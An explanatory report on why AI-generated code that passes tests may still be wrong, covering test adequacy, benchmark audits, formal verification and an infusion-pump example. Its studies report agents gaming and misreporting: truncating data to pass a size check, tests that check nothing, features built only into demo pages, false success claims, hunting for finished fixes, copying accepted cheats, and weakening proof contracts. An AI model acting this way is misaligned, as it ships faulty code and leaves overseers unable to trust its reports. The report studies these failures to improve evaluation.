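Code can pass its tests and still be wrong because tests try few inputs. Yu and colleagues describe a task in Django, a toolkit for building websites, in which the code had to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The correct patch converts the password to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so twenty-five patches that left out the conversion passed, though they would fail on a password stored as a number. *OJBench* (2025), which uses problems from programming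 competitions, found that every model's score fell as the number of test cases grew.

A test can also use the right input but check too little of the result. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a program had to save a compressed snapshot, and the test checked that the snapshot was smaller than an earlier one. The agent's code cut the end off the compressed data to make it shorter, with the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The file could no longer be unpacked, but the test checked only its length.

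Tests that an agent writes for its own code tend to repeat any misunderstanding in that code, and they can also check nothing. *TensorBench* (2026) used two language models to search 1,393 agent runs for suspicious patterns, including added tests that pass whatever the code does. The models flagged at most 1.5% of runs for five of the seven agents, but 5.4% for Gemini 3.1 and 17.0% for Qwen3, mainly because of such tests.

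### How to find out whether tests are good enough

*Structural coverage* is the share of a program's parts that the tests execute. Statement coverage counts lines of code, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, such as air being present or absent. Some safety standards require coverage for certification. Coverage is useful for showing which parts the tests never reached. Yu and colleagues traced which lines of a project affect a patch or depend on it, found which of those lines no test ran, and had a model write tests for them.

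Tests with high coverage can still miss faults. The thirty-second blockage test runs the line that sounds the pump's alarm, so that line counts as covered even though it runs too late. Coverage also doesn't reveal missing code, because it measures only the lines that exist. If the pump routine had no hard limit, the tests could still cover 100% of the routine's lines.

*Mutation testing* measures how well a program's tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on all of them. A mutant is caught if any test fails and survives if every test passes. The mutation score is the number of mutants caught divided by the number that behave differently from the original program.

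A mutation tool might change the number of blocked readings that triggers the pump's alarm from 10 to 20. The alarm would then sound after about twenty seconds, and the thirty-second test would still pass. An engineer would see from the surviving mutant that no test checks the deadline, and would have good reason to write one even without knowing that 10 was wrong.

Some mutants, which are deliberately altered copies of the code, behave exactly like the original. For example, replacing "at least 10" with "more than 9" has no effect when counting whole readings. No test can catch such mutants, so somebody has to recognise them and leave them out. Traditional tools make mechanical changes, such as swapping a plus sign for a minus, but Yu and colleagues had a language model write mutants that resemble plausible mistakes. Three models voted on whether each mutant was relevant to the task and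 whether it was equivalent to the correct fix. Another model then wrote tests to reject the wrong mutants and loosened any test that had rejected an equivalent one.

*Property-based testing* tackles the shortage of inputs. The tester writes down a rule that must hold in every case, and a program generates hundreds or thousands of cases and tries to break it. This example checks the pump's alarm against random patterns of blockage, using stand-ins for the pump, alarm and log:

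```python
import random

for trial in range(1000):
    alarm = FakeAlarm()
    routine = Infusion(FakePump(), alarm, FakeLog())
    blocked_seconds = 0
    for second in range(60):
        blocked = random.random() < 0.7
        routine.every_second(air=False, blocked=blocked)
        blocked_seconds = blocked_seconds + 1 if blocked else 0
        if blocked_seconds == 5:
            assert alarm.has_sounded
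```

The fifth blocked reading in a row comes four to five seconds after the blockage begins to register, so the alarm should have sounded by then. The faulty routine fails this test almost immediately, but that result depends on how often the generator produces blocked readings. If each reading has a 70% chance of being blocked, most simulated minutes contain five in a row. At 1%, there would almost certainly be no such run in all thousand minutes, and the faulty routine would pass because the test never checked the alarm.

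*Comparison with a reference program*, also known as differential testing, gets its oracle from a second program that does the same job. The tester runs both on the same inputs and looks for differences. Wang and colleagues used this method to compare generated patches with the human programmer's patch. In one task, a geometry library that refuses points with imaginary coordinates was also refusing ordinary points in a certain mode. The generated patch turned the check off in that mode, which removed the unwanted error but also let bad input through. A new test that created a point with an imaginary coordinate exposed the difference between the two patches.

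Code can differ from the reference solution without being wrong, because the reference also reflects its author's free choices, such as the wording of an error message. Yao and colleagues therefore have a model write each new test from the task description. They accept a test as evidence only if the reference solution passes it, the solution under audit fails it, and a reviewing model judges that the task required the behaviour. The method needs a trusted reference, which a new product usually lacks. An engineer can sometimes write a slow, simple version of one part, such as the dose conversion, and compare its results with those of the product's code. If the same model writes both versions, they may contain the same mistake.

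Adding tests can also cause correct code to be rejected, because a test can be wrong or too strict. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests cut the average share of wrong solutions that passed, from 8.27% to 2.11%. But on 134 of 257 problems, they also rejected some solutions previously counted as correct. A few of those solutions were in fact wrong, while others were rejected by tests that were too strict. OpenAI found the same problem in the existing tests of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench that engineers had already screened. It examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. Most of those defects would make the tests reject correct fixes.

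### How many wrong solutions the benchmarks accepted

Researchers have applied these methods to solutions that had already counted as correct. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Verified and to a smaller set, SWE-bench Lite, and corrected how the software read the test results. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of the original projects to review generated patches as they would review a colleague's.

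| Audit | Benchmark | Method | Result among passing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Comparison with the human patch, then inspection | About 11% wrong (estimate) |
| *UTBoost* | SWE-bench Lite and Verified | Extra tests | 345 wrong patches (176 and 169) |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Coverage and mutation testing | 2,184 of 11,041 rejected (19.8%) |
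| METR | SWE-bench Verified | Review by maintainers | About half not good enough to merge |
| Yao and colleagues | Five benchmarks | New tests for each solution | 1,545 of 4,487 broke a requirement (34.4%) |

Stronger tests can change which agent ranks first. On Yu and colleagues' tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

METR's figure is the highest partly because maintainers judge more than how the code behaves. They rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they didn't fix the fault or broke something else. METR also mixed in human patches that the projects had already accepted, without saying who wrote them, and the maintainers rejected about a third of these. METR's figure of about half already allows for that strictness. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and unlike human programmers, the models had no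 chance to respond to comments.

Yao and colleagues' audit is the most recent and covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. It found that 34.4% of passing solutions broke a requirement, but that figure depends heavily on one benchmark, DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the passing solutions and 80% of those that broke a requirement. Without DeepSWE, the share falls to 18.6%. DeepSWE's own share was 43.5%, which is striking because its creators wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weak ones that come with open-source fixes. SWE-bench Verified had the lowest share, at 7.6%.

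That 7.6% is well below the 19.8% that Yu and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different agents and used different criteria to separate faults from free choices. The method made a large difference on DeepSWE, where Yao and colleagues tried three on the same 2,848 passing solutions. Yu and colleagues' method rejected 8.6% of them. The full audit, which examined each solution separately, rejected 43.5%. A version that took less work, reusing tests from a few audited solutions on all the others, rejected 64.0%, but the full audit rejected only about half of those same solutions. Much of the disagreement concerned requirements that the task had left vague. GPT-5.5 did the auditing, so a misreading of the task could also have survived the review.

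The share of tasks with weak tests can differ widely from the share of passing solutions that are wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, are broken in some way. Tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 4.1% of tasks according to an AI-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to human engineers. Yao and colleagues, however, rejected 29.2% of the passing solutions on the same benchmark. Part of the gap may come from tests whose weakness is noticed only when a particular wrong solution passes them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) has since repaired some of the tasks and discarded others, leaving 642.

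These audits measure false acceptance on benchmarks, mostly for repairs to open-source software, and none gives a rate for pump code. They do show that code that passes a respectable set of tests, even one written by experts, still has a substantial chance of being wrong.

### Building to the test

Code can pass every test and still lack what was asked for, even when the tests are correct and the agent never sees how they work. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports this result from a small controlled experiment at Microsoft.

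The agents had to rebuild a data table in a different web framework. Microsoft uses the table in products such as Teams, and users can sort it, select rows, resize columns and move around it with the keyboard. The agents had the complete original program, so there was little doubt about how the table should behave. The instructions required a reusable library of components that other programmers could put into their own applications, and specifically ruled out a one-piece demonstration.

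The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a browser and check that it behaves like the original. A library does nothing visible on its own, so the tests need a demonstration page that uses it. The original program passes all 222 tests, as would any correct rebuild.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent did the job 18 times, with three runs each for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent had no access to the tests, and the researchers ran them afterwards. In the second, it could run the tests while working and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Its instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition also gave access to the tests but dropped that caution and some of the other guidance.

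Ma and colleagues then checked where four features were implemented: sorting, selection, resizing and keyboard navigation. A feature bypassed the library if the demonstration page contained its own version. In those cases, the library's version was either unused or missing. The table gives each run's test score out of 222, followed in brackets by the number of features that bypassed the library.

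| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) |
| Tests available, with the caution | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) |
| Tests available, without the caution | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

Access to the tests raised almost every score to 221 or 222. But in seven of the twelve runs with access, at least one feature worked only in the demonstration page. A programmer who installed the library from one of these runs would get a table without some of the features that had passed the tests. Nobody could tell this from the scores, because runs with a perfect 222 had anywhere from zero to three features missing from the library.

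To confirm what they had read in the code, the researchers used ablation, disabling one part of a program to see what depends on it. They replaced the library's version of a feature with code that does nothing and reran that feature's tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. The same change to a Claude run that used its library properly caused 12 of the 29 tests to fail. Disabling the twelve features that the inspection had marked as dead code made no difference to the results.

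The agents' closing messages did not help either. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent reported "222 passed", but the final count was 221. It also reported a finished component library with sorting, selection and resizing, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library in it.

The one GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a real but incomplete library, much like the runs without access. This suggests that the shortcut came from working towards the tests rather than from having them. The runs without access missed between 33 and 74 of the 222 behaviours. They relied on unit tests that the agents wrote themselves, which check small pieces of code separately.

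The study covers only eighteen runs, on one task, with one coding agent and two models that newer versions have since replaced. Ma and colleagues claim only that this can happen, and leave open how often. The comparison is also uneven, because agents without the tests had no reason to build a demonstration page. None did, so they could only put the features in the library. The researchers tested those libraries with small pages of their own. This is also a good remedy, because a test page written by someone other than the agent can pass only if the library itself works.

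Engineers test pump code on a simulated pump, and an agent that builds both might put the hard limit in the simulation instead of the pump code. Every test of the limit would pass, but the real pump would have no limit. *SpecBench* (2026) reports a related problem in programs of 1,500 to 110,000 lines, where agents did well on tests by building features in isolation from one another.

### Deliberate gaming of tests

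An agent can also cheat by passing a test in a way it has reason to know is not allowed. Researchers call this reward hacking. Examples include changing the tests, looking up a solution the agent was supposed to work out itself, and writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents difficult assignments with an opportunity to cheat. Averaged over ten kinds of work, the cheating rate ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In the software category, the agent had to repair a fault while the project's history contained the finished repair. Depending on the agent, it went looking for that repair in 0% to 68% of tasks. Three agents scored 0%, including GPT-6 Sol, whose overall cheating rate was 72%, so good conduct in one kind of work is weak evidence of good conduct in another.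 Telling agents not to cheat often lowered the rates but didn't reliably prevent cheating. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted.

Cheating can also spread when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code was bound to fail it. The rules forbade writing code to fit the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

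Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat had been accepted than after. Among warned agents, 20% copied a cheat with no label, while 82% copied one labelled as accepted.

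The setting was designed to tempt agents to cheat, since honest code could never pass every test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The rates therefore don't show how often agents would cheat in ordinary projects. But real test suites do contain mistakes, and an agent that fits its code to a wrong test introduces a fault into the product. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, so that other agents don't see a successful cheat and copy it.

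### Security flaws

Functional tests check that a program does its job when people use it as intended. An attacker might instead type program code into a box meant for a name. If the tests don't include such input, code with a serious security flaw can pass them.

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws, regularly tests generated code for them. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the average security pass rate at 56% across more than 100 models, so about 44% of tasks produced code with a risky flaw. Veracode's earlier average was 55%, so the rate has barely improved. The generated code compiles nearly every time, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026). Of the eleven models new to the summer 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Models built for coding averaged 51%, about the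 same as general ones.

Veracode benefits commercially when people worry about insecure code, so independent confirmation would be useful. Its tests cover only four programming languages and four kinds of flaw, so 56% isn't the share of all generated code that is secure. The results differ greatly by type of flaw. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a pass rate of 15% for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker use a website to run code in another visitor's browser. A web page that nurses use to monitor pumps could have this flaw and still display every reading correctly.

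A security requirement can be tested like any other instruction once someone has written it down. For the pump, the requirement might be "ignore any command to change the rate unless it comes from a logged-in clinician". The test would send a command to change the rate without a login and check that the rate stays the same.

### Behaviour nobody asked for

Generated code can do everything it was asked to do and also things it wasn't. Wang and colleagues examined 77 passing patches that behaved differently from the human programmer's version. In 27.3% of them, the difference was that the generated patch changed more behaviour than the human one. Not all of these changes were harmful, and the researchers judged only 28.6% of the 77 patches to be certainly wrong. But METR's maintainers rejected some patches for breaking other parts of the project.

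Tests often miss additions because people write them from the list of things the program should do. For example, the model might add code to the pump routine that restarts the flow when air is no longer detected. This violates none of the five instructions as written, but if a nurse had opened the line to deal with the air, the pump would start again without warning. A test that only introduces air and checks that the pump stops would still pass.

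Regression tests catch an addition only if it changes behavior they already cover. Running the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs, and examining any difference that no instruction explains, finds more additions. Coverage also helps. Yao and colleagues' audit lists the parts of each patch that the benchmark's tests never ran, then checks whether the task called for them. The restart line in the pump routine would be on that list, and an engineer could ask which of the five instructions it was meant to carry out.

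## What does a proof about generated code establish?

*Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that code meets a specification written in logic. Unlike a test, it covers every input that the specification allows. It suits generated code because the proof holds no matter who or what wrote the program. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and that he would choose proved AI code over handwritten code. But a proof covers only what the specification states, and it assumes several facts about the machine that the code runs on.

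### The hard limit as a contract

The second pump instruction was to refuse any rate above a hard limit. To prove that code does this, an engineer first writes the instruction as a *contract*. A contract states *preconditions*, which must be true when a function starts, and *postconditions*, which the function must make true by the time it finishes. Here is a C version of the pump's dose conversion, with a contract in ACSL, a specification language for C. The contract is written in a special comment, so the compiler ignores it.

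```c
#define HARD_LIMIT 10000      /* microlitres per hour */

/*@ requires dose >= 0 && conc > 0;
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  0 <= \result <= HARD_LIMIT;
*/
int safe_rate(int dose, int conc) {
    int rate = dose / conc;
    if (rate > HARD_LIMIT)
        return 0;
    return rate;
}
```

The dose is in micrograms per hour and the concentration in micrograms per microlitre, so dividing the dose by the concentration gives microlitres per hour. The limit of 10,000 microlitres per hour is the same 10 mL per hour as before. The `requires` line gives the preconditions and the `ensures` line gives the postcondition, where `\result` is the value the function returns. The `assigns` line states that the function changes no other data. This version rejects an order by returning 0, which leaves the pump stopped.

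A verification tool turns the code and its contract into *proof obligations*, logical statements that must all be true if the code meets the contract. Frama-C, an open-source tool for C, works backwards from the postcondition:

1. The returned value must lie between 0 and 10,000.
2. If the rate is above 10,000, the function returns 0, which does lie between 0 and 10,000.
3. If the rate is 10,000 or less, the function returns the rate, so the rate itself must lie between 0 and 10,000.
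4. The rate is `dose / conc`, so the tool puts that in place of "the rate".

What remains to prove is this:

For all *dose* ≥ 0 and *conc* > 0, if *dose*/*conc* ≤ 10,000, then 0 ≤ *dose*/*conc* ≤ 10,000.

The upper bound is already in the assumption. The lower bound holds because dividing a non-negative number by a positive one can't give a negative result. A separate obligation, that the function never divides by zero, follows from *conc* > 0.

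The tool passes each obligation to a solver, such as Z3, which looks for a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy the preconditions but break the conclusion. The solver analyzes the formula instead of trying values one at a time. With 32-bit integers, the preconditions allow about 4.6 billion billion pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 146 years. If the comparison had an extra zero, making it `rate > 100000`, the solver could return a dose of 20,000 and a concentration of 1, for which the function returns twice the limit.

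This postcondition is weaker than the instruction. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy it, and so would one that cut an excessive order down to the limit instead of refusing it. Two more lines rule out both:

```c
ensures dose / conc >  HARD_LIMIT ==> \result == 0;
ensures dose / conc <= HARD_LIMIT ==> \result == dose / conc;
```

The preconditions matter just as much, because the proof doesn't cover a concentration of zero. Every function that calls `safe_rate` must be proved never to pass zero. If the number comes from an unverified keypad, the program has to check it when it receives it. Contradictory preconditions are worse, because no input can satisfy them. Any postcondition then follows, and the tool reports a successful but vacuous proof.

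### Loops and proof assistants

A tool can't work backwards through a loop when it doesn't know how many times the loop will run. The programmer therefore supplies an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. As in mathematical induction, the tool proves that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass preserves it. It also proves that the invariant implies the postcondition once the loop ends.

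*From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a function that finds the first position in a list holding a given value. On a pump, such a function could find the first blocked reading in a log. A suitable invariant is that the function has either found no match so far or recorded a match with none before it. When the invariant left out the condition that no earlier entry matches, Frama-C proved 21 of 22 obligations. When the code stepped through the list by memory address and returned at the first match, the tool proved 10 of 19 before running out of time. That code is correct, so a failed proof isn't evidence of a fault. A version with a plain counter and the full invariant passed all 24 of its obligations.

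A *proof assistant*, such as Rocq or Lean, can handle arguments that a solver cannot. Somebody writes the argument step by step, and a small program checks every step. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls proof assistants the most powerful and trustworthy formal tools, but notes that even experts find using them slow and error-prone. CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Rocq, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Language models can now write many of these proofs. Kleppmann considers this one of their best uses, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

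### Sending failed proofs back to the model

The usual way to generate verified code is a loop:

1. A person or a model writes the contract.
2. A model writes the code and any invariants.
3. A tool produces the proof obligations and tries to prove each one.
4. If any fail, the tool's messages go into the model's next prompt.
5. The loop repeats until every obligation passes or the budget runs out.

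If a model left the hard limit out of `safe_rate`, for example, the message might include a dose of 10,001 with a concentration of 1. The model could then add the missing comparison.

*Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software* (Patil, Ung and Nyberg, 2024) proposed such a loop, called spec2code. The first trial left out the repair step to see how well single attempts would do. It used three Scania truck modules, which warn of low fluid, switch on the brake lights and start the backup power steering. The team derived 32 ACSL specifications by hand from Scania's written ones. One required the brake lights to be enabled if the truck was in a normal or limited emergency state and the supply voltage wasn't low.

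The trial, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, showed that generated code could be formally correct even without repair. The modules were favourable cases. Each had 150 to 400 lines and no loops, and the researchers had replaced calls to the rest of the truck's software with simple variables. They also compared the generated programs with handwritten ones, in case the specifications were incomplete.

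VeCoGen, another tool from 2024, generated candidate C programs from an ACSL contract and then had the model repair the ones that failed.

Wang and Sun's tool, VeriGen-C, has GPT-5.4 write the code, the invariants and the contract from a request in ordinary language. When a proof fails, the model diagnoses the cause. The tool allows up to five attempts to repair the contract and invariants alone. If the structure of the code seems to be the obstacle, it allows up to three more attempts, which can also change the code. The table compares this with a single attempt by the same model. The last column counts programs whose contract still contained something specific to the request.

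| Task set | Tasks | Proved, single attempt | Proved, VeriGen-C | Proved, with a relevant contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X | 164 | 13 | 95 | 73 |
| FM-Bench | 70 | 31 | 61 | 56 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite | 201 | 21 | 142 | 118 |

Repair accounts for much of the improvement, since 155 of VeriGen-C's 298 proved programs passed only after at least one repair. Guidance on writing provable code, such as using named counters instead of memory addresses, also helped a great deal. Without it, the same loop proved only 37 programs on HumanEval-X. All the tasks were single functions, and the researchers excluded problems that didn't fit that form.

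This loop often repairs the contract and leaves the code alone, so if the code falls short of the contract, a model can make the proof succeed by weakening the contract. Wang and Sun therefore check each contract against the request after the proof, and rejected 51 of the 298. The check accepts a contract that covers only one branch of the request, so a contract that passes may still be incomplete. For a pump, an engineer could write and lock the contract and let the model change only the code and the invariants.

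The tool's messages also affect how well repair works. In one case study, *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang, 2026) found that an agent with the same configuration could complete a project's proofs in Rocq but not in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Fang's explanation is that when an attempt fails, Rocq shows exactly what remains to be proved, so the agent can work on that next.

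### Correct scripts without a proof

A verifier can fail to verify correct code or fail to catch incorrect code. Councilman and colleagues measured both kinds of error for Astrogator, their verifier for Ansible server scripts. Astrogator expresses the user's request as a formal query worded much like English, so the user can read and confirm it. It then works out what the script would do, using symbols in place of particular values, and compares the result with the query.

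Generated scripts often contain errors that would be easy to miss in a test. For example, a script that installs the numpy package for every user can use Python's own installer on Red Hat Enterprise Linux but not on Debian. Many generated scripts used it on both, and they would have passed a test on a Red Hat server.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. Suppose a model writes 100 scripts, 60 of them correct. At those rates, Astrogator would verify about 50 of the correct ones. If it also accepted the 8% of incorrect scripts it failed to identify, about three of the 53 accepted scripts would be wrong, or 6%. The share would be lower if it reached no verdict on some of those incorrect scripts. Councilman and colleagues don't expect their method to work for every language. Ansible is a specialised language, and programs in such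 languages are often easier to analyse.

### A controller that was safe and stuck

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies proof to generated code for industrial machinery. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 174 controllers for a simulated steel mill, which rolls a hot slab thinner over several passes. Each controller is a Python function that chooses how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The team wrote 11 specifications and used a program to translate the controllers into formulas for the Z3 solver.

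Z3 proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers: they never roll the slab thinner than the target, never exceed the limit on a single pass, and never ask for a negative reduction. It proved a fourth property for 98 controllers and a fifth for 45, and found two counterexamples to the fifth. Where the translator couldn't translate the code, for instance because the code read from an array, the team instead used tests with 207 inputs, most of them random. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller.

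The best controller still got stuck on 5 of 42 jobs outside the range it was developed on. In one, it had to thin a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. It reached 5.400015 mm, leaving 3.400015 mm to go, slightly more than the 3.4 mm the mill allowed in one pass at that point. The controller's finishing rule therefore didn't apply, and it set a pass of 0.5 mm instead. The mill treats anything under 1 mm as no pass, so the slab's thickness didn't change, and the controller repeated the same setting until the run ended.

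The three safety properties held throughout because the slab wasn't getting thinner and so couldn't become too thin. Siboni and colleagues note that one more specification would have exposed the fault. It would require the controller to request at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mill allows a 1 mm pass.

The specifications also covered only the controller's choices, not the forces those choices put on the mill. Over 81 simulated jobs, the best controller broke force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for a simple handwritten one.

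The audit tool itself had a serious fault. When its translator reached code it couldn't handle, it kept an old value, so Z3 checked a formula that didn't match the program. For 63 controllers, this produced invalid proofs that the thinning of the slab varied with thickness in the required way. One of the 63 was the best controller, which violates that property, and none of the 207 test inputs revealed the violation. The team corrected the translator before producing its final results, and concluded that verification tools for generated code need tests of their own.

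### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, applied proof to far more code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. People wrote these libraries, so the project provides evidence about how well a model can prove things but little about how well it writes code. The same kind of proof would work on generated code.

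The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches open-source software for faults by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input up to 64 MB would cause a failure.

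EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points. Each proof concerns whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed assertion (a check written into the code) or a memory-safety error, such as writing outside the space set aside for data. Attackers often exploit memory errors to take over a program, so ruling them out for every permitted input is valuable.

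The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are very long. According to OpenNET, a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of Rocq, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. At the pace of the CompCert project, writing all 180 million lines would have taken nearly 13,000 person-years. The comparison is rough, because a model may need many more lines than an expert for the same argument, but it shows why nobody attempted the work by hand.

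OpenNET reports that during the proof attempt Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A library with such a bug has no valid proof until someone fixes it, so trying to write the proof is also a way to look for bugs.

However, "no crash" is a narrow property. An image library that turned every picture upside down could satisfy it. So could a dose conversion that multiplied instead of dividing, if the numbers stayed within range. The guarantees also cover only the chosen entry points, and only up to 64 MB. In at least one case, Claude proved a stronger property, namely that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format matches the published standard.

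The proofs also apply only to particular compiled copies of the libraries. The team compiled them for RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design, with musl, a compact version of the standard C library. Most people run them on x86 or ARM processors with a different C library, glibc, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). The machine instructions on a user's computer therefore usually differ from the ones Claude reasoned about.

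### What a proof takes for granted

Leip's own project, at the security firms Zellic and V12, came closer to ordinary computers, with a Lean proof that covers every run of an x86 program using glibc, from launch to exit. Even simple operations are complicated on such a system. The glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the version the team had to analyse, while musl's has 14 on RISC-V.

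The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, that the operating system doesn't refuse certain requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem also allows the program to crash or get stuck while glibc starts up, before the program's own code begins. That may be acceptable for a desktop program, but not for a pump.

A proof about C source code carries over to the device only if the compiler translates the code correctly. A proof about the compiled program removes this large assumption because it concerns the instructions that the processor will run. It still depends on a description of how the processor behaves.

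Some proofs are about a separate model of the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 describe a software toolkit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs. But a proof about the Lean description applies to the real toolkit only if the two behave alike, which somebody has to show separately.

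The software underneath a verified program can also be faulty. In one experiment, Claude fuzzed a file-compression library whose code had been proved correct in Lean, running it more than 105 million times. It found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proof had assumed that the runtime worked. The error was not in the part of Lean that checks proofs.

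Timing requires extra assumptions, because an ordinary contract relates a function's inputs to its outputs and doesn't cover time. An engineer could require the pump's alarm to sound by the fifth call in a row that reports a blockage. The routine with the late alarm would fail that proof, since it waits for ten. The corrected routine would pass, but the proof would guarantee an alarm within five seconds only if the surrounding system calls the routine once per second and the routine finishes promptly each time. The Scania modules also depend on a scheduler, which calls each one every 10 milliseconds. Engineers have to check the schedule separately, by analysing the longest time each routine can take or by measuring it on the device.

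### How much is left to trust

Supporters of formal verification reply that these assumptions are few and open to inspection. Leip argues that although proofs grow with the size of the program, nobody has to read them because a machine checks them. People need to examine only the proof checker, the description of the processor and operating system, and the statement about the particular program. Many projects can share the work of examining the first two, and the third is much shorter than the proof. Kleppmann adds that the proof checker is a small program and is itself verified, which makes it very hard for a false proof to pass.

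This is a good answer to the worry that a model will write a plausible but invalid proof, but a less complete one to the failures described above. Z3 reasoned correctly about the steel mill, but the translator had given it the wrong formula. A translator written for one project has had very little scrutiny, while many users have examined proof checkers for years. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but takes little confidence from the claim that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for very different things.

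It is useful to ask what such a claim proves and what it assumes. For `safe_rate`, the proof shows that the function returns the converted dose if it is within the hard limit and 0 if it isn't, for any dose that isn't negative and any positive concentration. It assumes that another part of the program has rejected a concentration of zero, that the compiler and processor work as described, and that the motor delivers the rate it receives. An engineer can prove the first assumption in the same way as the limit, but has to check the last by measuring a real pump.

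## Does the specification say what was meant?

In `safe_rate`, the contract and the code both use `HARD_LIMIT`. If an engineer had typed an extra zero in its definition, the proof would still succeed, and the pump would accept rates up to ten times the intended limit. A proof compares code with a specification, so it can't reveal a mistake that both contain. A specification is *faithful* when it accepts exactly the behaviour that the person wanted.

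### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. An obvious postcondition is that the output must be in order:

For all positions *i* < *j* in the output, output[*i*] ≤ output[*j*].

This function satisfies it:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

A specification for sorting a list of numbers should require the output to be in order and to be a *permutation* of the input, meaning that every number appears exactly as often as before. Each input then has only one permitted output. If the specification required only order, a verifier would accept a function that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input would still allow a list of zeros. Requiring the same values as well would still allow 3, 1, 3 to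 become 1, 1, 3.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a specification of this kind for the harder task of sorting only the numbers at every third position. The specification needs a permutation clause, an ordering clause for those positions, and a clause requiring all the other numbers to stay in place.

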